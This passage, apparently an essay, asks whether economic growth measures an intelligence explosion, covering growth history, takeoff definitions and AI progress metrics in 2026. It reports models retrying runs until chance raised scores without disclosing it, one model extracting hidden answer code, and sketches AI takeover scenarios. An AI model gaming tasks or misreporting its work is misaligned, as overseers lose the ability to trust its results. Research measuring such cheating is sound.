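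Early farming societies seem to have been well short of such a threshold. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate of about 0.25 for the gain of the loop in which more people make more inventions, which then support more people. If "gain" has its usual meaning, a 1% rise in population leads to another 0.25%, then 0.06%, and so on, for a total of about 1.33%. The gain would have to reach 1 for growth to sustain itself. With a gain of 0.25, population growth would soon fade unless something else, such as better seed or new land, kept driving it.

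### Technologies that left the growth rate alone

Steam, electricity and computers changed far more kinds of work than most inventions do, so they should have been good candidates if one technology could easily start a new growth mode. Hanson writes that electronic computing and communication, like language and writing, did not seem to change the growth rate at the time. He thinks they may have been necessary for later speed-ups but not enough to cause one.

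Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water from a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better design in 1769. Philippon estimates that British productivity grew 0.2% to 0.35% a year from 1650 until about 1830, when growth rose to 0.9%. If steam caused that rise, the rise came about sixty years after Watt's patent and more than a century after Newcomen's engine.

Computers fit Hanson's view best. Philippon found that American productivity has risen by about the same amount each year since 1947, which means its percentage growth rate has fallen. That period includes the introduction of mainframes, personal computers and the internet.

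Electricity is harder for Hanson to dismiss. In Philippon's figures, the yearly gain became about eight times as large around 1930, as electricity and the internal combustion engine spread. But both technologies contributed to that jump. Percentage growth also fell from 4.2% to 0.9% over the next ninety years, so even electricity did not produce a lasting new growth rate.

A technology can matter a great deal without changing the growth rate. An invention that raises output by 20% over forty years adds about 0.46 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterwards. If it arrives just as an older technology's effect runs out, the growth rate stays the same, though it would have fallen without the invention. An economy may need a steady supply of such inventions to keep growing at its usual pace.

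### What set off industry?

Historians know much more about the start of industry than about the start of farming, but they haven't settled on a cause. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* summarises an influential account by the economic historian Robert Allen. In this account, expanding trade made England richer, especially its cloth makers, and pushed up wages. England also had plenty of cheap coal, which people were already burning in place of wood. High wages and cheap fuel made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, which might have lost money where wages were low. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also supported wider literacy and numeracy. Together these conditions led to coal-powered machinery and organised research in the nineteenth century.

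Lenton and Scheffer add several feedbacks. Coal and iron are heavy, so mine owners needed better transport. The new routes then carried cotton and finished goods to more customers, and the larger market attracted more investment. They also mention England's run of good harvests between 1715 and 1750, which made food cheap and left people with more to spend on manufactured goods.

Coal can't explain the whole speed-up. Growth was already rising between 1500 and 1800, and Garfinkel agreed that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century. Christiano added that many industries accelerated without relying on fossil fuels.

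In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson names new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies, as the main cause of the industrial speed-up, rather than the steam engine or any other single invention. He had guessed in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that such networks became possible only once the economy reached a critical scale and density. He considers this the least certain of his explanations for the great speed-ups. If he is right, the cause was a new way for people to work together, which had no single inventor and took generations to build.

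Christiano had objected that if many separate causes change at different times, growth should speed up gradually. Garfinkel answered that the causes didn't have to be separate, since economic historians often describe something like a chain reaction between them, which is a cascade in Yudkowsky's sense. But Garfinkel found such accounts "never all that satisfying". Christiano replied that if the earlier conditions had already sped up growth greatly before the supposed tipping point, then that speed-up was mostly what he wanted to forecast.

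Machines also explain only part of the lasting rise in income per person. At first, output grew faster than population. Later, parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each one, so population growth no longer used up as much of the gain. According to Lenton and Scheffer, Britain took nearly a century to go from more than six children per woman to fewer than three. Any single cause of modern growth would have to explain both this change and the factories.

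### Looking for jumps in individual technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technology, from the size of ships to the strength of explosives. The researchers extended each past trend and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, 100 years of progress have come in five, a jump of 95 years.

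In a study of 38 measures of technological progress, researchers found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Among them were the first large Egyptian pyramid, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the measures had at least one such jump. The true share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose measures they expected to contain jumps.

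Most of the jumps were in narrow measures. The 16 measures that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps to at least ten years ahead of trend, while the other 22 had 0.7. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while earlier explosives had reached only about twice its power, but nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, put output per worker perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, yet American cotton production grew just as fast before it as after. World product is much broader than any of these measures, so a single invention should affect it even less.

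However, a single discovery can change the rate of progress in a narrow field. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that 15 of the 38 trends sharply changed speed at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The clearest case is the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the discovery of a new ceramic in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about fourteen times as fast. Printing had a smaller effect, shortening the time it took the number of books in western Europe to double from 104 years to 43.

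The pyramids had no such lasting effect. The record height for a structure rose from 5 metres to 13 over seven thousand years, and then Egyptian builders reached 146.5 metres in about a century. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Grace also found a case much like Christiano's two kinds of food. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then gained speed more quickly than ships did, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. The record jumped that year, although aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years.

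## Is economic growth a good measure of an intelligence explosion?

Economic output could be a misleading measure of progress in AI, just as the record for crossing the Atlantic did not reflect sixteen years of progress in aeroplanes. By late 2026, AI had proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and computer science, yet economists could barely find its effect on American productivity.

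Whether economic growth is a good measure of an intelligence explosion depends on how the measure is used. If faster growth is part of the definition, then an AI that transformed science without changing economic output would not count as an intelligence explosion. Growth can also be a sign that an explosion is under way, though it may appear late or not at all. Hanson instead uses past growth as a guide to how fast the next change could be, and bases his forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks on it.

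### Why Hanson measures output and Yudkowsky doesn't

Hanson wants a measure that covers everything people do. A program can top the chess ratings without helping anyone grow food or build a house. Economic output combines all these activities, weighted by price, and includes an ability only once someone uses it. Output can also be roughly estimated from population for thousands of years before anyone kept accounts, and no test of ability goes back that far.

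Yudkowsky thought economics worked best for things people produce over and over. A factory's thousandth tractor costs about as much as its nine-hundredth, so the price of a tractor is a useful number. A discovery happens only once, and its cost has little to do with what it makes possible.

Suppose a chemist spends a year finding a fertiliser that raises harvests by 20%, and farmers take thirty years to adopt it. In the year of the discovery, the work adds little more than the chemist's salary to output. Harvests then grow by an extra 0.6% a year for thirty years, so anyone judging the pace of discovery by harvests would see steady progress even if nobody discovered anything else in that time.

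The delay before an idea affects the economy matters more to Yudkowsky than to Hanson because they want to predict different things. Hanson asks when the world as a whole will be able to do more, and an idea doesn't add to that ability until someone applies it. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that becomes very capable before it has sold anything, so he needs a measure of cumulative thought that doesn't depend on sales.

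### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

In debates about AI, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts summarizes his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries), and says the criteria for when a takeoff has happened are generally unclear.

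Christiano instead proposed a test based on output, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. He expected very powerful AI, which might raise growth to 50% a year, to come before incredibly powerful AI, and he thought the gap would probably be years.

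*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to argue that even a slow takeoff would give little warning. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, human output stays at 1, and AI output triples every year. The table follows this example from four years before AI output matches human output.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
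| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but total output seems to take off within about three years. The arithmetic is the same as in Christiano's example of food people make and food they find.

By his test, the takeoff in the table only just counts as fast. Total output rises 1.98-fold in the four years before it first doubles in a single year. If human output also grew by 3% a year, the rise would be 2.2-fold and the takeoff would count as slow. Progress in AI is the same in both cases, so the test can give opposite results for the same technology.

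Yudkowsky has said he expects no four-year doubling of output. In his main scenario, growth stays near 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone and transforms the world. If he is right, output would give no useful warning. But a long period of very fast growth with people still in charge would count against his view, so he and Christiano disagree about something observable.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses another objection, that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. Strong AI tools could then exist for years without making everyone rich, and someone who had correctly expected gradual progress in AI would fail Christiano's test.

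Davidson avoids this problem by measuring what AI could do instead of what people let it do. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the main measure is the number of years between AI that could readily do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to train. This measure keeps the wide coverage that Hanson values, but someone has to judge what an AI "could readily" do in a workplace that has never tried it.

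### Could the decisive moment come before growth speeds up?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that people should care most about a point of no return, after which they have lost most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI could lead to both that point and faster growth. But the two may require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays, so neither is a reliable guide to when the other will happen.

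Kokotajlo thinks gaining political or military control might take less time than raising growth across the whole economy, which requires designing products, building factories and competing with established companies. Control might also be possible while AI is still expensive. A political faction could find a very capable AI worth a million dollars a day, whereas an AI that replaces ordinary workers has to be cheaper than they are. Rival superpowers might also keep their best systems off the market.

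Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't clearly speed up until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that population growth was already well above its earlier rate by 1700, and suggested looking at individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument still held. He also warned against relying heavily on historical analogies like this one.

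In one of his scenarios, companies take years to deploy AI widely. Its obvious progress alarms everyone well before growth speeds up, and growth eventually goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In another, a government suddenly builds an AI as capable as a person, but an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents. Because the AI is so expensive, output still doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test.

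Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, including whether small failures give warning, whether people are alarmed, and whether many groups have advanced AI. World output is easy to measure, but he thought it mattered more for a definition to capture the right thing than to be precise. He granted that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide than world output.

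A stronger reply is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so we should expect some extra growth first. Kokotajlo answered that speeding up world growth might require automating, say, 30% of the tasks people do, and by then AI might well be able to do the few tasks that are enough for a takeover. Neither side has evidence about which tasks would be enough.

His argument is a good reason not to wait for growth before acting on AI risk. It is less convincing as an argument against using growth to judge how fast AI is improving, because people could also lose control early in a gradual improvement. Kokotajlo separately objects to forecasting AI from past growth. Faster growth would be an effect of better AI, so he compares this to predicting fossil fuel use by extending the trend in global temperature.

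### Why ability can outrun output

Suppose that building a boat takes 100 hours of work, with 10 for drawing plans and 90 for construction. An AI then starts making perfect plans without any human work. The people who drew plans can help with construction, but each boat still needs 90 hours of it, so 100 hours of work now produces 100 / 90, or about 1.11 boats. Output can't rise by more than about 11%, however good the AI becomes at planning.

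This assumes that nobody can do without construction and that it never gets any cheaper. On those assumptions, if a task makes up a share *s* of all costs and becomes *k* times cheaper, output is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of costs | Task 10 times cheaper | Task 1,000 times cheaper | Task free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

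In the first row, an AI that gets a hundred times better at its task adds only about one percentage point to output, which is too little to notice in national accounts. The improvement could still matter a great deal if the task were weapons design or AI research. The limit is lower if the planners can't learn construction, and higher if customers switch to boats that need more planning and less construction.

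Slow adoption adds to the delay. Electricity, for example, took decades to reach most factories. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the Federal Reserve, find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the use of AI is growing rapidly but that most American firms use it little or not at all. They expect it to have large and lasting effects on productivity, but ChatGPT had been available for only three and a half years when they wrote.

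GDP also leaves out benefits that have no price. As evidence that AI speeds up research, Carollo and colleagues cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. GDP includes the computing used to produce such a proof but not the value of knowing the answer, since nobody sells it.

Consumers also get unpriced benefits. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains to shoppers from online retail and to households from good internet access. A shopper who saves an hour's trip gains something that may never appear in GDP.

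### When machines can do most of the work

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace most human labour would differ from earlier technologies. A tractor still needs a driver, and a country can't build more drivers when it gets richer. If AI could do the driver's job and most others, a country could use its output to build more AI workers.

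A standard formula for output shows why that matters:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, A is technology, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%, because each worker gets less out of a second machine than out of the first. Doubling K and L together doubles output. If more labour also means more research, A rises too, and output more than doubles. This restores the feedback in Kremer's theory, with machines in place of people.

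Growth could be fast even without new ideas. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines, including the ones that do human work, produces 50 cents of output a year, and their owners spend half of that output on more machines. If nothing wears out, the economy grows 25% a year and doubles about every three years.

The boat example still applies unless AI can do nearly everything. If people must do the work that makes up the last 10% of costs, output can rise tenfold before it stops growing. If that rise took twenty years, growth would average about 12% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown, and then fall back. While this was happening, it would be hard to tell from the growth figures alone whether it was a level effect or a lasting new growth mode.

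Erdil and Besiroglu also considered regulation, shortages of physical inputs and slow automation. They thought most of the objections they examined were unlikely to be decisive, but too strong to allow high confidence in explosive growth. Their model, like the others that produce very fast growth, depends on machines taking over nearly every task, which has not happened yet.

### Ability and output in late 2026

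In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proof that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The same AI work settled another open question, showing that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

AI also improved at work that people pay for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the company's announcement.

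The effect on output looks tiny in comparison. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put the data-centre boom into the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy and found that it had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Spending on data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American GDP. Including the accompanying stock-market boom raises the effect to about 0.6%.

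But Furman's 0.3% does not measure what AI can do. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the AI it will run works well. Furman left out any productivity gains from using AI and discussed them separately, finding the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the pickup seems to have started before generative AI spread.

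Market value, the measure Kokotajlo preferred, has moved much more. Seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. By Furman's figures, their combined value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about a technology for years.

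One interpretation is that output lags behind ability. The share of freelance projects that AI agents could complete rose from about 2.5% to 41% in a year, and firms had hardly had time to reorganise around this. Even a 41% success rate may save less work than you would expect. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours and checking the AI's attempt takes two. The average project would still need about 7.9 hours of human work, two for checking and 5.9 for redoing failures, which is only about a fifth less than without AI.

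### Has an explosion begun?

Alternatively, an intelligence explosion may not have begun, which would explain why output hasn't jumped. An explosion requires AI to improve AI, and proving theorems or finishing freelance projects is not the same as inventing better ways to train models.

Owen and Bye (2026) tested that more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

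Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of its gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the fact that Sol's technique slowed training and excluding improvements that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, and their write-ups gave little or no indication of this.

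Newer models already knew about the human method but still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out the idea. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, although progress had been exceptionally fast. Their test covers one invention in one area, and a model that fails it could still save human researchers a lot of time.

A month later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would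 stop it from continuing.

These results are compatible, because Owen and Bye tested AI working alone while METR studied people and AI working together. METR's results are better evidence about the actual pace of research, but outsiders can't check much of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

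Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the assessment with Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. The policy includes a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice its earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said it might reach this threshold soon, but Cotra thought it already had.

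In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) had an AI redraw the published graph and suggested that a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the points quite well. If that pattern is right, part of the apparent acceleration is a level effect, but the graph includes too few models to determine how much.

Even a true doubling of speed doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. Suppose AI ability doubles in twelve months, then doubles again in six with AI's help. Two doublings aren't enough to tell whether that speedup will happen again. If it was a one-time gain, later doublings also take six months. If each doubling speeds up research again by the same factor, later ones take three months, then six weeks, and so on, so infinitely many fit into the first two years.

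Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but he is less sure about the second, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A doubling of speed shows that computing power was not already a tight limit, but it could still become one later. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that an intelligence explosion after that is far from inevitable.

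*My picture of the present in AI* gives an earlier estimate that AI makes engineering in a laboratory 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. The limits that reduce AI's effect on economic output can therefore also reduce its effect on AI research.

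### More direct measures of AI progress

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish measures of how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. AI's share of research would be closer to the definition of an intelligence explosion than economic output is, but a large share doesn't guarantee fast progress. If AI writes thousands of programs that nobody would otherwise have written, its share of the work rises, but the important experiments don't finish any sooner.

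METR's best-known measure is a model's "time horizon," the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, and later found that they doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models. That raises yearly growth from about 3.3-fold to roughly tenfold.

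The measure has become harder to use as models have improved. METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The original test is also now too easy to measure the best models well.

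Text prediction is harder to distort in that way, because the model has no task to cheat on. It is measured by perplexity, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model always gives the correct next word a one in eight chance, its perplexity is 8, the same as if it were choosing at random among eight words. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI companies and argued that most of what models can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

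OpenAI published results for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This is the largest acceleration in any of these measures, but the faster period had lasted less than a year.

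In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepted that perplexity is an excellent research tool but objected to using it to limit AI development. It covers only the first stage of training and misses the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. Companies could also manipulate it, and a perplexity limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

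Kaplan's first objection also counts against perplexity as a measure of an intelligence explosion, and good evidence supports the objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that the capabilities of reasoning models that anyone can download still rose at a fixed perplexity, about 52% as fast as those of the best such models. The same may not be true of the leading companies' private models.

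Companies could also manipulate perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice anything so obvious, though perhaps not a subtler version. Companies have much less reason to try this if nobody is using perplexity to impose a limit.

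Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of ability. Progress on three of them sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress on the fourth, based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, followed a single straight trend. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have prepared them for these conditions.

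| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 3.5 months | 2 |
| Capabilities of Anthropic's models | March 2024 to October 2025 | since October 2025 | about 2 |
| Logarithm of perplexity, OpenAI | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | 7 |
| WeirdML tasks | steady | steady | none |

The speed-ups in the table aren't directly comparable, partly because they cover different periods. The scales also lack a natural unit. Nobody knows whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as large an improvement as going from one-week to two-week tasks. Output is better in this respect, because prices put haircuts and steel on the same scale.

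Revenue from AI is a possible compromise, since it is measured in dollars and responds sooner than GDP. Carollo and colleagues report that companies that produce AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. But revenue leaves out the work AI does inside the companies that build it, where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.
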